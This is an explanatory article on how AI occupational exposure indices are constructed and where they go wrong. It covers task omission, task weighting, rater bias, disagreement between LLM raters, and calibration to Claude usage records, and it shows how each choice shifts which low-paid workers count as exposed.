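The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, is based on abilities rather than tasks. It links ten areas of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling, to the 52 abilities in O*NET, which range from understanding speech to keeping an arm and hand steady. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief comparing the main indices, people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how closely each area of AI related to each ability. Felten and his colleagues then weighted the abilities by their importance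 in each occupation. They later adapted the index to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023).

Michael Webb's 2020 index compares the wording of patents with that of O*NET tasks. Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", took pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in the task descriptions. If many AI patents had titles about diagnosing diseases, a job that involved diagnosing diseases would score higher. According to the ILO's brief, the method avoids experts' biases but can miss subtler meanings, and companies don't patent many important AI systems. Like Autor and Thompson's expertise scores, the method also misses anything the job descriptions leave out.

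The ILO's own index relies more on workers' judgments. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from the Polish government's list of 29,753. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland to each rate how far generative AI could automate 35 tasks. Each person's tasks came at random from their own broad occupational group, so clerical workers, for example, rated clerical tasks.

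Labor market specialists then reviewed 608 of the tasks. For example, they lowered the score for one welding task from the workers' average of 0.43 out of 1 to 0.05. Two LLMs compared the workers' scores with the specialists' and proposed final scores, including 0.05 for the welding task. The LLMs then estimated scores for the tasks the specialists hadn't reviewed. Finally, an LLM used all these results as examples to score the 3,265 tasks in the ILO's international classification.

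An occupation reaches the highest of the ILO's four exposure groups only if its task scores average at least 0.6 and don't vary much. Thirteen occupations are in this group, most of them clerical. The ILO accounts for variation because an occupation whose tasks all score 0.6 may change differently from one in which 60 percent of tasks score 1 and the rest score 0.

### Old scores in new studies

Earlier indices identified different workers as exposed. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates, first published in 2013, used experts' judgments of 70 occupations to predict the risk of computerization for 702. The ILO's brief reports a correlation of -0.56 between their scores and wages, so lower-paid jobs tended to get higher risk scores. The correlation is positive for Webb's index (0.27), Eloundou and colleagues' (0.42) and AIOE (0.54). Frey and Osborne's experts had assumed that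 AI would not manage most creative, social and non-routine mental work, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The scores from 2021 and 2023 are also old by AI standards, but researchers still use them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues, in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), describe Eloundou and colleagues' figures as a central input to the debate on the future of work, and worry that policy studies repeat them without the original warnings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure of exposure to LLMs and also uses AIOE.

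The earlier indices' rankings of occupations may have lasted better than their estimates of how much work AI can do. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) introduced a new index for AI agents, which can browse the web, operate a computer and work for hours toward a goal. The index measures how much of each task a worker could hand over, instead of how much time an LLM would save. Even so, its occupation scores correlated at 0.93 with Eloundou and colleagues' and 0.89 with AIOE. A 2023 ranking may therefore still be useful for comparing broad types of work, but its figures don't measure what AI can do in 2026.

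### Two jobs with missing work

Eloundou and colleagues themselves warned that breaking occupations into tasks might mean that a study "systematically omits certain categories of skills or tasks". A hypothetical receptionist's job shows how such an omission could affect a score. In the first calculation, the four tasks in her job description make up her whole job. In the second, she spends 30 percent of her time deciding which patients are most urgent, a task that her job description omits and that AI is assumed not to speed up.

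| Work | Score | Share of listed work | Contribution | Share of actual work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | 1 | 30% | 0.300 | 21% | 0.210 |
| Keeping records | 1 | 25% | 0.250 | 17.5% | 0.175 |
| Completing insurance forms | 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 17.5% | 0.0875 |
| Answering and directing calls | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 14% | 0.070 |
| Judging urgency (unlisted) | 0 | | | 30% | 0 |
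| Total | | 100% | 0.775 | 100% | 0.5425 |

Her exposure falls from 0.775 to about 0.54, so the incomplete description overstated her exposure. If AI could halve the time she spends on triage without extra software, triage would score 1 and her exposure would instead rise to about 0.84, so the description would have understated it.

A job description can also understate exposure by leaving out tasks. A hypothetical home carer's description lists only washing, dressing and lifting, which all score 0, so her exposure score is 0. But she spends 20 percent of her time on paperwork. If paperwork scores 1, her true exposure is 0.20.

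Both results follow from one equation:

error in the score = share of work missing × (average score of listed work − average score of missing work)

For the receptionist, the error is 0.30 × (0.775 − 0), so the score is about 0.23 too high. For the carer, it is 0.20 × (0 − 1), so the score is 0.20 too low. Omitting work therefore makes a score too high when AI handles the missing work worse than the listed work, and too low when AI handles it better.

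Leaving tasks out of the job description can only make the exposure score too low if all the listed tasks score 0, and too high if they all score 1. Clerical jobs score high on most indices, so omitting work that AI does badly would tend to exaggerate their exposure. Hands-on care jobs score low, so omitting their paperwork would tend to understate their exposure. We can't tell from the equation how often either omission happens.

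Small errors can also matter more than large ones if a study counts workers above a cutoff. The receptionist's error is slightly larger than the carer's, but both of her scores are above one half, so she counts as highly exposed either way. The carer's score moves from 0 to 0.20, which adds the carer to the count of workers with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed.

Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labor AI systems depend on and whom companies often hire in poorer countries. Any index built only on O*NET's occupations will therefore have no separate score for them.

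### How much each task counts

Even with a complete list, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each task. They use several methods:

| Index | Weight of each task within an occupation |
|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | All tasks count equally |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Importance and frequency, as rated in O*NET |
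| Mouchel and colleagues | Share of time, estimated from O*NET answers on relevance and frequency |

Weighting tasks equally can exaggerate minor duties. Suppose a barber spends 80 percent of the day cutting hair, which scores 0, and 5 percent on each of four office tasks, which score 1. Weighted by time, the job's exposure is 0.20. With equal weights it is 0.80, because four of the five tasks are office work. Eloundou and colleagues noticed something similar when they ignored the importance of tasks and barbers ranked as having reasonably high exposure. However, using O*NET's importance ratings didn't change their overall findings much.

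Gmyrek and colleagues weighted all tasks equally because neither the Polish nor the international classification records how often people do each task or how important it is. Importance is a poor substitute for time spent. Recognizing that a caller needs an ambulance may be the most important thing a receptionist does all month, but it takes a few minutes. If O*NET's respondents treat a job's official duties as its important ones, weighting by importance will favor work that is already recognized.

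### What raters assume about a job

The clearest test of rater bias would be to have people or LLMs score the same task under different job titles, or with the worker described as a man or a woman, and compare the scores. None of the index papers described here reports such an experiment, so the evidence that job titles, status or gender affect exposure ratings is indirect.

In the ILO's survey, most of the clerical workers who rated tasks were women, but the men tended to give clerical tasks higher automation scores than the women did. In craft work and machine operation, most of the raters were men, and the women gave the higher scores. In these groups, workers of the less represented sex thought AI could automate more of the work.

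Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that men may see clerical tasks differently or be biased about them, and that men and women in the same group may do different work. Each person got a random selection of tasks, so men and women in a group should have seen similar lists on average, but they could still have understood the tasks differently. For 91.5 percent of the tasks, respondents didn't report doing anything similar in their own jobs, so even clerical workers were often judging unfamiliar work.

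Raters can also overstate the exposure of clerical work, as the ILO's index shows. In its first version, from 2023, tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments scored as high as 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues later called these scores too optimistic, because two years of experience with the tools had shown that people still had to do much of the work. They therefore lowered the average scores of many clerical occupations, though clerical work remained the most exposed group.

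They also tried to stop the two LLMs from automatically siding with the specialists. The instructions described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the specialists as having more theoretical knowledge. This was sensible, but they didn't report how the LLMs would have scored the tasks without this description.

Hiding job titles from raters removes one source of prejudice but also useful information. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales and other financial transactions, covered both casino cashiers who cash checks in person and online merchants who send confirmations by email. GPT-4 did see the occupations, and it rated high-wage occupations as slightly more exposed than the human raters did. If the titles had made GPT-4 think well-paid work was beyond AI, it should have rated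 those occupations as less exposed than the humans did. But GPT-4 also rated different units of work and had slightly different instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of job titles.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) deliberately has its AI raters consider the occupation when rating a task. For example, "Draft written correspondence" gets different ratings for a legal secretary and a chief executive, because the paper describes the secretary's letters as routine and based on templates, and the executive's as high-stakes and strategic. That distinction is often fair, but a legal secretary's letter can also have serious consequences if it gets a court deadline wrong, and a chief executive may send plenty of routine thank-you notes. Telling raters to consider the occupation lets them use real differences between jobs, but it also leaves room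 for assumptions about status.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño instead give one rating to a task that appears under several occupations, so the secretary's and the executive's letters would have the same score if O*NET described them identically. This prevents the job title from changing the score, but it also leaves out any real difference in difficulty.

The status bias in the letter-writing example would exaggerate the exposure scores of lower-status work, such as secretaries' work, because raters would assume that AI could easily learn it. Status bias would hide exposure only if raters underestimated how much of a low-status job AI can do, as with the home carer's paperwork.

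Mouchel and colleagues give their AI raters more background about each occupation, including survey ratings of how much responsibility workers have for other people's health and safety and how repetitive the work is. They tell the raters not to let this background override the task itself. If receptionists rated their responsibility for patients as high, that rating could make up for some of what the task list leaves out. But a rating that was too low could affect the score of every task in the occupation.

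### The choice of AI rater

Exposure scores can depend heavily on which LLM does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to three newer LLMs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5). Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the LLMs, and pairs of LLMs agreed on as few as 57 percent of the tasks.

These differences affected estimates of AI's effect on work. Yin and colleagues compared how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed workers. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which LLM rated exposure. For counties, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant using one LLM's scores, but positive and not significant using another's.

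Lund and colleagues report that the LLMs disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical tasks. They think this is because such work depends heavily on judgment, relationships and knowledge that is hard to put into words. Reception and nursing care plausibly fit that description, but so does managing a building site, which means the disagreement isn't limited to low-status jobs.

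*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that researchers should base scores on outside evidence, make them open to inspection and update them regularly. That would expose some of the raters' assumptions. However, outside evidence can have gaps, because news reports and academic studies may also cover software engineers more than hospital receptionists.

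### How broad categories hide differences

O*NET lists medical receptionists and secretaries under one heading, so both get the same exposure score even if every task is scored correctly. If the true exposure is 0.54 for receptionists and 0.80 for secretaries, and there are equal numbers of both, the shared score is 0.67, which is too high for receptionists and too low for secretaries.

The Polish task list used for the ILO's index has the same imbalance as the DOT. It divides craft work into 407 occupations and machine operation into 348, but clerical work into only 71. Gmyrek and colleagues partly made up for this by sampling clerical tasks at a higher rate. Their survey included 256 clerical tasks and 354 craft tasks, although the list has fewer than a fifth as many clerical tasks as craft tasks. The extra ratings can make the scores for listed clerical tasks more reliable, but they can't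 separate jobs that the classification has already combined.

Translating occupations between countries can make the categories much broader. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that an earlier method Espinal Maya used gave 440 Colombian occupations only nine sets of tasks, so a doctor and a schoolteacher could get the same exposure score just because both are professionals. Their new method has 403 sets of tasks but still assumes that people in other countries do their jobs the way Americans do.

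### Whether the indices mainly measure mental work

Exposure scores often rise with skill labels, even though the labels aren't used to calculate them. Eloundou and colleagues reported the share of workers in occupations with more than half of their work exposed, by O*NET's five preparation bands. On their middle measure of exposure, the share was zero in the lowest band, 6 percent in the second, 35 percent in the fourth and 26 percent in the highest. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), graduates ranked 25 percentile points higher for exposure than workers whose education stopped at secondary level, and differences in occupation explained nearly all of the gap.

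This could simply mean that LLMs are better at desk work than at plumbing. But Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most-cited indices mostly measure how much mental work a job involves and add little that is specific to AI. Across 773 occupations, Rai compared AIOE, GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and Webb's index with separate measures of mental and manual ability:

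| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4's ratings | Webb's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| AIOE | | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.86 | | -0.03 |

AIOE (-0.91) and GPT-4's ratings (-0.83) also had strong negative correlations with manual ability. A single underlying factor explained about 88 percent of the variation among the areas of AI used to calculate AIOE, so an occupation that scored high for exposure to image recognition usually scored high for the other areas too.

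Rai found that occupations with higher scores on AIOE or GPT-4's ratings tend to pay more, but among jobs with similar mental content, the more exposed ones pay less. Unless a study controls for mental content, any fall in pay it finds in "exposed" jobs could therefore reflect anything that affects office and professional work, such as high interest rates or a slump in technology hiring.

The correlations alone don't prove that the two indices are wrong. LLMs work with language and analysis, so an accurate exposure score should also be higher for mental work. AIOE is also built from ratings of abilities, so it's unsurprising that it closely matches another measure of ability. Webb's index avoids this problem but isn't necessarily better, because Rai didn't test whether overlap with patents is a good measure of what AI can do.

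Rai's findings do show another way an overlooked skill can affect exposure scores. If O*NET's analysts underrate the reasoning and listening that reception work takes, AIOE will probably understate the job's exposure. The same failure to recognize a receptionist's judgment can raise her score on another index if it leaves triage out of the task list, as in the invented example.

### An index based on what AI can learn

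In their new index, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink replace the question about saving time with an estimate of how feasible it would be to train an AI system to do each task through reinforcement learning. In this method, a system attempts a task repeatedly and gets a reward when it does well. Developers increasingly use it to improve AI systems, and it works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the result.

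An LLM first decides whether each task needs a human body. If it does, the task scores 0, which happened for 44 percent of tasks. The LLM rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether someone can verify the result, how varied the task is, how quickly feedback arrives and whether the task produces something concrete to inspect. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average the eight ratings and convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 5.5 becomes 50. They then combine the task scores for each occupation, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings.

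AI ratings agreed far more closely on this index than on the older rubric. Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied the main ratings, and its occupation scores correlated at 0.971 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and 0.965 with GLM-5.3's. Task-level correlations among the three ranged from 0.868 to 0.898. GLM-5.3 scored occupations somewhat higher, averaging 33.1, compared with 29.0 for Gemini and 29.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. That difference is small compared with the one Yin and colleagues found, though the two studies used different LLMs as well as different rubrics.

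Some of the agreement probably comes from the first step, where the LLMs gave the same answer at least 93 percent of the time on whether a task needed a body. The zeros they shared for nearly half of all tasks would raise the correlations. The LLMs also used the same O*NET descriptions, so their agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are complete.

The new index resembles the old one largely because both separate physical from digital work. Across all tasks, its occupation scores correlated at 0.912 with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. With physical tasks removed, that correlation fell to 0.379, and the correlation with the human ratings was slightly negative (-0.10). This fits Rai's argument that the older scores mostly distinguish mental from manual work. They are less informative about which kinds of office work AI is likely to take over.

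Some workers with low scores on the older measure score high on the new one, including power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers. They write little, but their work has clear results and fast feedback, which suits reinforcement learning. About 3 million of the 94 million jobs in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's October 2022 data are in occupations that score below the median on the older measure and above it on the new one. These jobs pay an average of $75,798, compared with $93,783 for all jobs and $122,970 for the reverse group, which has high exposure on the older measure and low exposure on the new one. The data come from public professional profiles, which probably leave out many low-paid workers.

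This is some evidence that the older scores miss exposure among workers with below-average pay, but the main cause seems to be that the scores focus on text, not that people look down on the jobs. Air traffic control, for example, is not a low-status job. The new index also gives some of its highest scores to clerical workers, such as data entry keyers and payroll clerks, whom the older indices already ranked as highly exposed.

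At the other end, 47 occupations score exactly zero, including dishwashers, maids and histology technicians, who prepare tissue samples in laboratories. Any digital work missing from their O*NET lists can only have made their scores too low, as with the invented home carer.

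## How records of AI use change who counts as exposed

A theoretical exposure score can be high for a task that nobody has given to an AI system. *Observed exposure* counts a task only if usage records show people using an AI system for it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated it for American occupations from usage records for Claude, the AI system made by their employer, Anthropic. Mouchel and colleagues later used the same data to adjust theoretical scores. In their adjusted index, almost none of the lowest-paid workers count as highly exposed.

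### From usage records to a score

A task has to pass two tests to get any observed exposure. It needs at least 100 work-related records, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, which implies roughly 4 million records in all. It also needs a score of at least 0.5 in GPT-4's 2023 ratings, meaning that an LLM could halve the time it takes, alone or with extra software. A task that fails either test scores 0. For a task that passes both, the formula, as Mouchel and colleagues present it, amounts to this:

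task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of recorded use

Automated use includes conversations where someone hands Claude the whole task, and all traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude. A task scores 0.5 if people use Claude only to help them do it, and 1 if its use is fully automated.

Suppose the task is completing insurance forms. The records contain 200 conversations in the Claude app, 60 of them automated, and 200 requests from companies' software, all counted as automated. Automated uses are therefore 260 of 400, or 65 percent, so the task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825. If the forms take up a quarter of a receptionist's time, they add about 0.21 to her job's observed exposure. If none of her other tasks reaches 100 records, her total is 0.21. On the older scale, her score for the same four listed tasks was 0.775.

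The forms scored only 0.5 on that scale because they needed extra software, but they score 0.825 here. The 2023 rating only determines whether a task qualifies, so observed exposure can be higher than theoretical exposure. A real example is *data entry keyers*, whose observed exposure is 67 percent, while their theoretical exposure is between 39 and 52 percent according to ratings by three newer AI models in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*.

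The threshold of 100 records can affect a task's score more than any other part of the formula. With 99 records instead of 400, the insurance forms would score 0. Massenkoff and McCrory also divide the records among tasks with very similar descriptions, so a common activity that O*NET lists as several similar tasks could miss the threshold in all of them. They acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step" but report that occupations rank very similarly under many alternatives.

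The second test makes the measure depend on GPT-4's ratings from 2023. About 3 percent of Claude's recorded use is for tasks that GPT-4 rated 0, and this use cannot raise an occupation's score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns that such a hybrid score is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI, because it is partly based on theoretical ratings.

### What a zero can mean

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. The figure for all computing and mathematical occupations is 33 percent, compared with 94 percent on the 2023 scale. Anthropic reports that 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, are in occupations with no observed exposure. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than those with none.

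A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, that people use it too rarely to reach 100 records, or that they use another company's product. GPT-4 gave a full score to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing this task. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating is right and suggest that laws, special software or the need for human review could limit the use of AI for such tasks. A pharmacy might also already use a specialized product for this task, and that use would not appear in Claude's records.

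A survey of workers can distinguish between some of these possibilities because it doesn't depend on one company's customers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans whether they used generative AI for their jobs, then showed each person the ten most important activities O*NET lists for their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. The four surveys, from August 2025 to May 2026, covered about 13,900 workers.

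Some people in low-paid jobs use AI at work, including 11.3 percent of fast food and counter workers, 11.3 percent of maids and housekeepers, and 13.8 percent of janitors. These shares are well below the 45 percent of all workers who used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026, but recording them as zero would be wrong. For some individual activities, however, nobody reported using AI, including collecting specimens from patients, driving vehicles to work sites and preparing treatment rooms, so a zero for a physical task is often correct.

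The survey also shows that workers in occupations with high theoretical exposure may use AI very little. Based on the general relationship between the 2023 scores and AI use, Bick and colleagues would have expected 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks to use AI, but only 7.6 percent did. For medical secretaries and administrative assistants, the expected figure was 61 percent and the actual figure was 16.8 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest limited technical skills, confidential records and compliance rules as reasons. Low scores can also greatly underestimate AI use in manual jobs. Among construction equipment operators, the expected figure was 19.5 percent, but 60.7 percent used AI.

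Workers' low use of AI is weak evidence that their jobs are safe, since an automated telephone system can replace a receptionist who has never opened an AI program. Observed exposure counts that system's traffic as automated use for some task if it runs on Claude, but not if it runs on another company's model. Yin and Ogut (2026) similarly argue in *Who Uses AI?* that usage records are better at capturing how AI helps people who use it than how it replaces people who don't.

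Even when AI use is recorded, it may be counted toward the wrong occupation. Programs that sort conversations into O*NET tasks have access to the text but usually not to the user's job. A nurse who asks an AI system to tidy up a patient summary may therefore add to the count for editing documents, which O*NET lists for other occupations. In one dataset, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing, although the occupations for which O*NET lists editing employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was spread across 332 types of work activity in their survey and in an early release of Claude data. The correlation was only 0.34.

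### Seven AI raters, with and without help

Mouchel and colleagues designed their study to show how much an index depends on how researchers build it. They had seven AI models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in a recent version of O*NET, which covered 923 occupations. For each pair, the models judged whether a 2026 AI system that can browse the web and work in office software could halve the time the task takes at the same quality. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them to repeat the ratings.

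The study varied two things. The first was *context*. With context, a rater saw up to five passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts, along with survey information about working conditions in the occupation. It also had to break the task into two to five parts and base its answer on the part that takes the most time. Without context, it saw little more than the descriptions of the occupation and the task. Because the study added all these aids at once, it can't show which of them changed the ratings.

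The second choice was *calibration*, or weighting the seven raters so that their combined scores match Anthropic's scores for the same tasks as closely as possible. Without calibration, all seven count equally. The two choices give four versions of the index, which Mouchel and colleagues compare with GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

Only 7.6 percent of the tasks used for calibration have any observed exposure, so Anthropic's average task score is 0.067. The raters' averages range from 0.205 to 0.369, and no weighted average of them can be below 0.205. To get the best available fit, calibration therefore favors the rater that gives the lowest scores. Qwen3 got 51 percent of the weight, and two other models got none.

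Mouchel and colleagues tried to limit this effect by giving less weight to a zero when the raters scored the task as one AI could do. If the seven raters' average score for an unused task is 0.6, the task counts only 40 percent as much as one with recorded use. This is reasonable because a zero can have many causes, but it also means that the raters' scores reduce the weight of evidence that contradicts them. When every zero counted fully, the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

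### Who drops out of the count

To see how the versions affect people at different pay levels, Mouchel and colleagues divided American workers into five roughly equal groups by the median wage of their occupation.

| Version of the index | Mean exposure, lowest-paid fifth | Mean exposure, highest-paid fifth | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 0.177 | 0.498 | 36.2 million |
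| Seven raters, no context or calibration | 0.257 | 0.734 | 69.0 million |
| Calibration only | 0.137 | 0.640 | 49.9 million |
| Context only | 0.127 | 0.493 | 39.0 million |
| Context and calibration | 0.086 | 0.418 | 30.1 million |

Between the 2023 ratings and the version with both context and calibration, mean exposure fell by about half in the lowest-paid fifth and by a sixth in the highest-paid fifth. The absolute falls were similar, at 0.091 and 0.080, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Reporting only that exposure halved for the lowest-paid workers would make the change sound more uneven than it was.

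The change is more lopsided when we count only workers in occupations that score above a cutoff. In the lowest-paid fifth, the share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7 to 0.5 percent, or from about 1.2 million people to 130,000. In the highest-paid fifth, it rose from 34.2 to 38.4 percent, or by about 1.1 million people. A retraining program that used this cutoff would drop nine in ten of the lowest-paid workers it would have covered under the 2023 ratings.

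The share of workers above the cutoff can rise while mean exposure falls, as happened among the highest-paid workers. Suppose two equally large occupations both score 0.48. If one drops to 0.05, as general pediatricians did, and the other rises to 0.60, their mean falls to about 0.33, but the share of workers above the cutoff rises from zero to half.

Most of the workers who dropped out of the count were in the four higher-paid fifths. The share above the cutoff fell from 33.7 to 23.9 percent in the second-lowest fifth and from 40.8 to 30.6 percent in the second-highest, which removed about 2.6 million workers from the count in each. Fewer workers in the lowest-paid fifth dropped out because few of them had initially counted as highly exposed.

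Records of Claude use account for less than half of the fall in mean exposure in the lowest-paid fifth. With context alone, before any calibration, mean exposure there had already fallen from 0.177 to 0.127. Without context, the seven raters, all newer AI models, had put it at 0.257, higher than GPT-4 did in 2023. The context, which consisted of articles, survey information and instructions, cut their estimate in half.

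### How much credit to give software that isn't there yet

A task has *integration-dependent exposure* if AI could speed it up only with additional software or access to an organization's systems. For instance, an AI system might need a clinic's appointment records before it could save a receptionist much time. In the 2023 ratings, 41 percent of tasks fell in this class or a related one for tasks that need image recognition. The seven raters, when given context, put only 12 to 24 percent in these two classes.

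All the results so far give these tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 with other amounts of credit:

| Credit for integration-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Context only | Context and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| One quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
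| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do when tasks that need extra software get no credit, and far fewer when those tasks get full credit. The counts change so much because many occupations are near the cutoff. If AI could speed up 40 percent of a job directly and another 30 percent with extra software, the job's exposure is 0.40 plus 0.30 times the credit, which passes the 0.5 cutoff once the credit is more than a third.

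How much credit to give tasks that depend on software nobody has built is a matter of judgment, because it depends on whether the index is meant to describe the present or warn about the future. Evidence about AI use can inform that judgment. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the 2023 scores correlated most strongly with AI use across occupations when these tasks got full credit (0.70), compared with half credit (0.63) or none (0.21). In records of Claude use, Mouchel and colleagues found that the same scores matched best at half credit (0.64) and less well at full credit (0.58).

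One likely reason is that the old category is out of date. The 2023 definition assumed that an LLM without extra software could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. Some tasks that needed extra software then no longer do. In the calibrated index, 18 percent of the tasks that the 2023 ratings classed as needing extra software moved up to direct exposure, while 41 percent moved down to no exposure. Researchers therefore have good reason to give these tasks substantial credit if they use the 2023 ratings, and less reason if they use newer ones.

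The wage results are available only with half credit for integration-dependent tasks. If low-paid jobs have relatively more of these tasks, full credit could bring some of the missing workers back into the count.

### Better scores for physical work, or one company's customers

The lower scores for low-paid jobs could be a correction. Many of these jobs are physical, and GPT-4 rated some physical work strangely in 2023. It gave a full exposure score to the task of assessing a fire and reporting by two-way radio, which firefighters do, and to the task of explaining to patients how their blood will be drawn, which phlebotomists do. The calibrated index gives both tasks 0.

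Mouchel and colleagues tested this explanation with a list of physical and non-physical tasks from researchers who study Microsoft's Copilot, so neither Claude's records nor its users influenced the list. They measured how often a randomly chosen non-physical task scored higher than a physical one, counting ties as half. The result was 81.5 percent for the 2023 ratings and 86.6 to 91.5 percent for the four new versions, compared with 50 percent by chance.

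However, the version with context and calibration did worst of the four. Part of its advantage over the 2023 ratings came from its finely graded scores, since the 2023 ratings have only three values. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded its scores to the same three values, it fell to 76.7 percent, below the 2023 ratings, while the other three versions stayed ahead. The correction therefore comes from the newer raters. Calibrating them to Claude's records made them worse at separating physical from non-physical work, because it also pushed many non-physical tasks close to zero.

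Calibration even made the index miss more of the recorded use of Claude. With context alone, the index classed 159 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use as unexposed. After calibration, it classed 304 of them as unexposed, almost a quarter. One of these is critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories, whose score fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Some of these low scores may still be fair, since people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

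The other explanation is that calibration reproduces the mix of people and tasks on one company's platform. Yin and Ogut found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer version but only 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment. Combined with the threshold of 100 records, such imbalances could cause a small amount of real use to be counted as zero. If two tasks benefit equally from AI but one belongs to an occupation with a twelfth as many Claude users, that task might have only 50 records while the other has 600.

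Yin and Ogut adjusted an index based on Claude's data so that each occupation counted according to its share of the workforce. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries near the top of the ranking. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund had followed the original ranking, 39 percent of the money would have gone to occupations that the adjusted ranking did not identify as exposed.

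The adjustment probably goes too far. It favors large occupations and treats the whole difference between an occupation's share of conversations and its share of employment as a distortion, although cooks may use Claude less than programmers partly because it helps them less with their work. The platform's data also don't identify users' occupations, so the 0.7 percent covers conversations about food preparation tasks, whether or not the users do that work. Yin and Ogut's index uses shares of conversations instead of Anthropic's threshold, so their figures don't measure the error in Anthropic's published index.

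One result supports using Claude's records. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. But when Yin and Ogut adjusted the measure to match the workforce, the relationship weakened by 45 percent. When they used workers' own reports of AI use instead, the relationship reversed, and occupations with more reported use had higher projected growth. Agreement with projections also doesn't show that a measure can predict actual job losses.

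The evidence favors the correction for clearly physical tasks and the platform explanation for much of what calibration adds. The low scores that come from context are harder to judge, because the news articles come from English-language outlets that emphasize business and technology and cover AI in offices much more than in kitchens or care homes. Mouchel and colleagues therefore advise reading a low score for a physical, low-wage job as a lack of documented uses for AI, not as proof that the job is safe. They suggest having people with experience in the occupations judge a random sample of disputed tasks, and calibrating to more than one company's data. The sample should include the paperwork that home carers and nursing aides do, because a zero is most likely to be wrong there.

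### Why lower pay doesn't settle the question of gender

Mouchel and colleagues don't report separate results for men and women, and these can't be inferred from their wage results because the lowest-paid fifth can include both hotel housekeepers, most of whom are women, and farm laborers, most of whom are men. Among broad occupational groups, the calibrated index fell furthest below the 2023 ratings in health care, office and administrative support, and protective services such as policing and firefighting. Women hold most of the jobs in the first two groups and men in the third.

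A usage-based measure can also leave out low-paid workers without leaving out women in general, since women made up a larger share of Anthropic's most exposed group than of the group with no exposure. Mouchel and colleagues have released their scores, so another researcher could check whether calibration lowers scores by different amounts in mostly female and mostly male occupations with similar pay. Until someone does, the study provides direct evidence about low-paid work but only indirect evidence about work that people undervalue because women do it.

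### Publishing the alternatives

Mouchel and colleagues propose that anyone offering an exposure index for policy use should state the choices behind it, publish the main results under plausible alternatives and update them regularly. They follow this advice by releasing their own index with and without calibration. They recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, and the calibrated version for users who want scores closer to actual use on one platform.

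A reader who sees only "30.1 million exposed workers" cannot know that equally careful calculations give 8.6 million or 45 million. Reporting all three figures would fix this, and would also make it harder for an agency to present a choice about whom to help as a technical finding.

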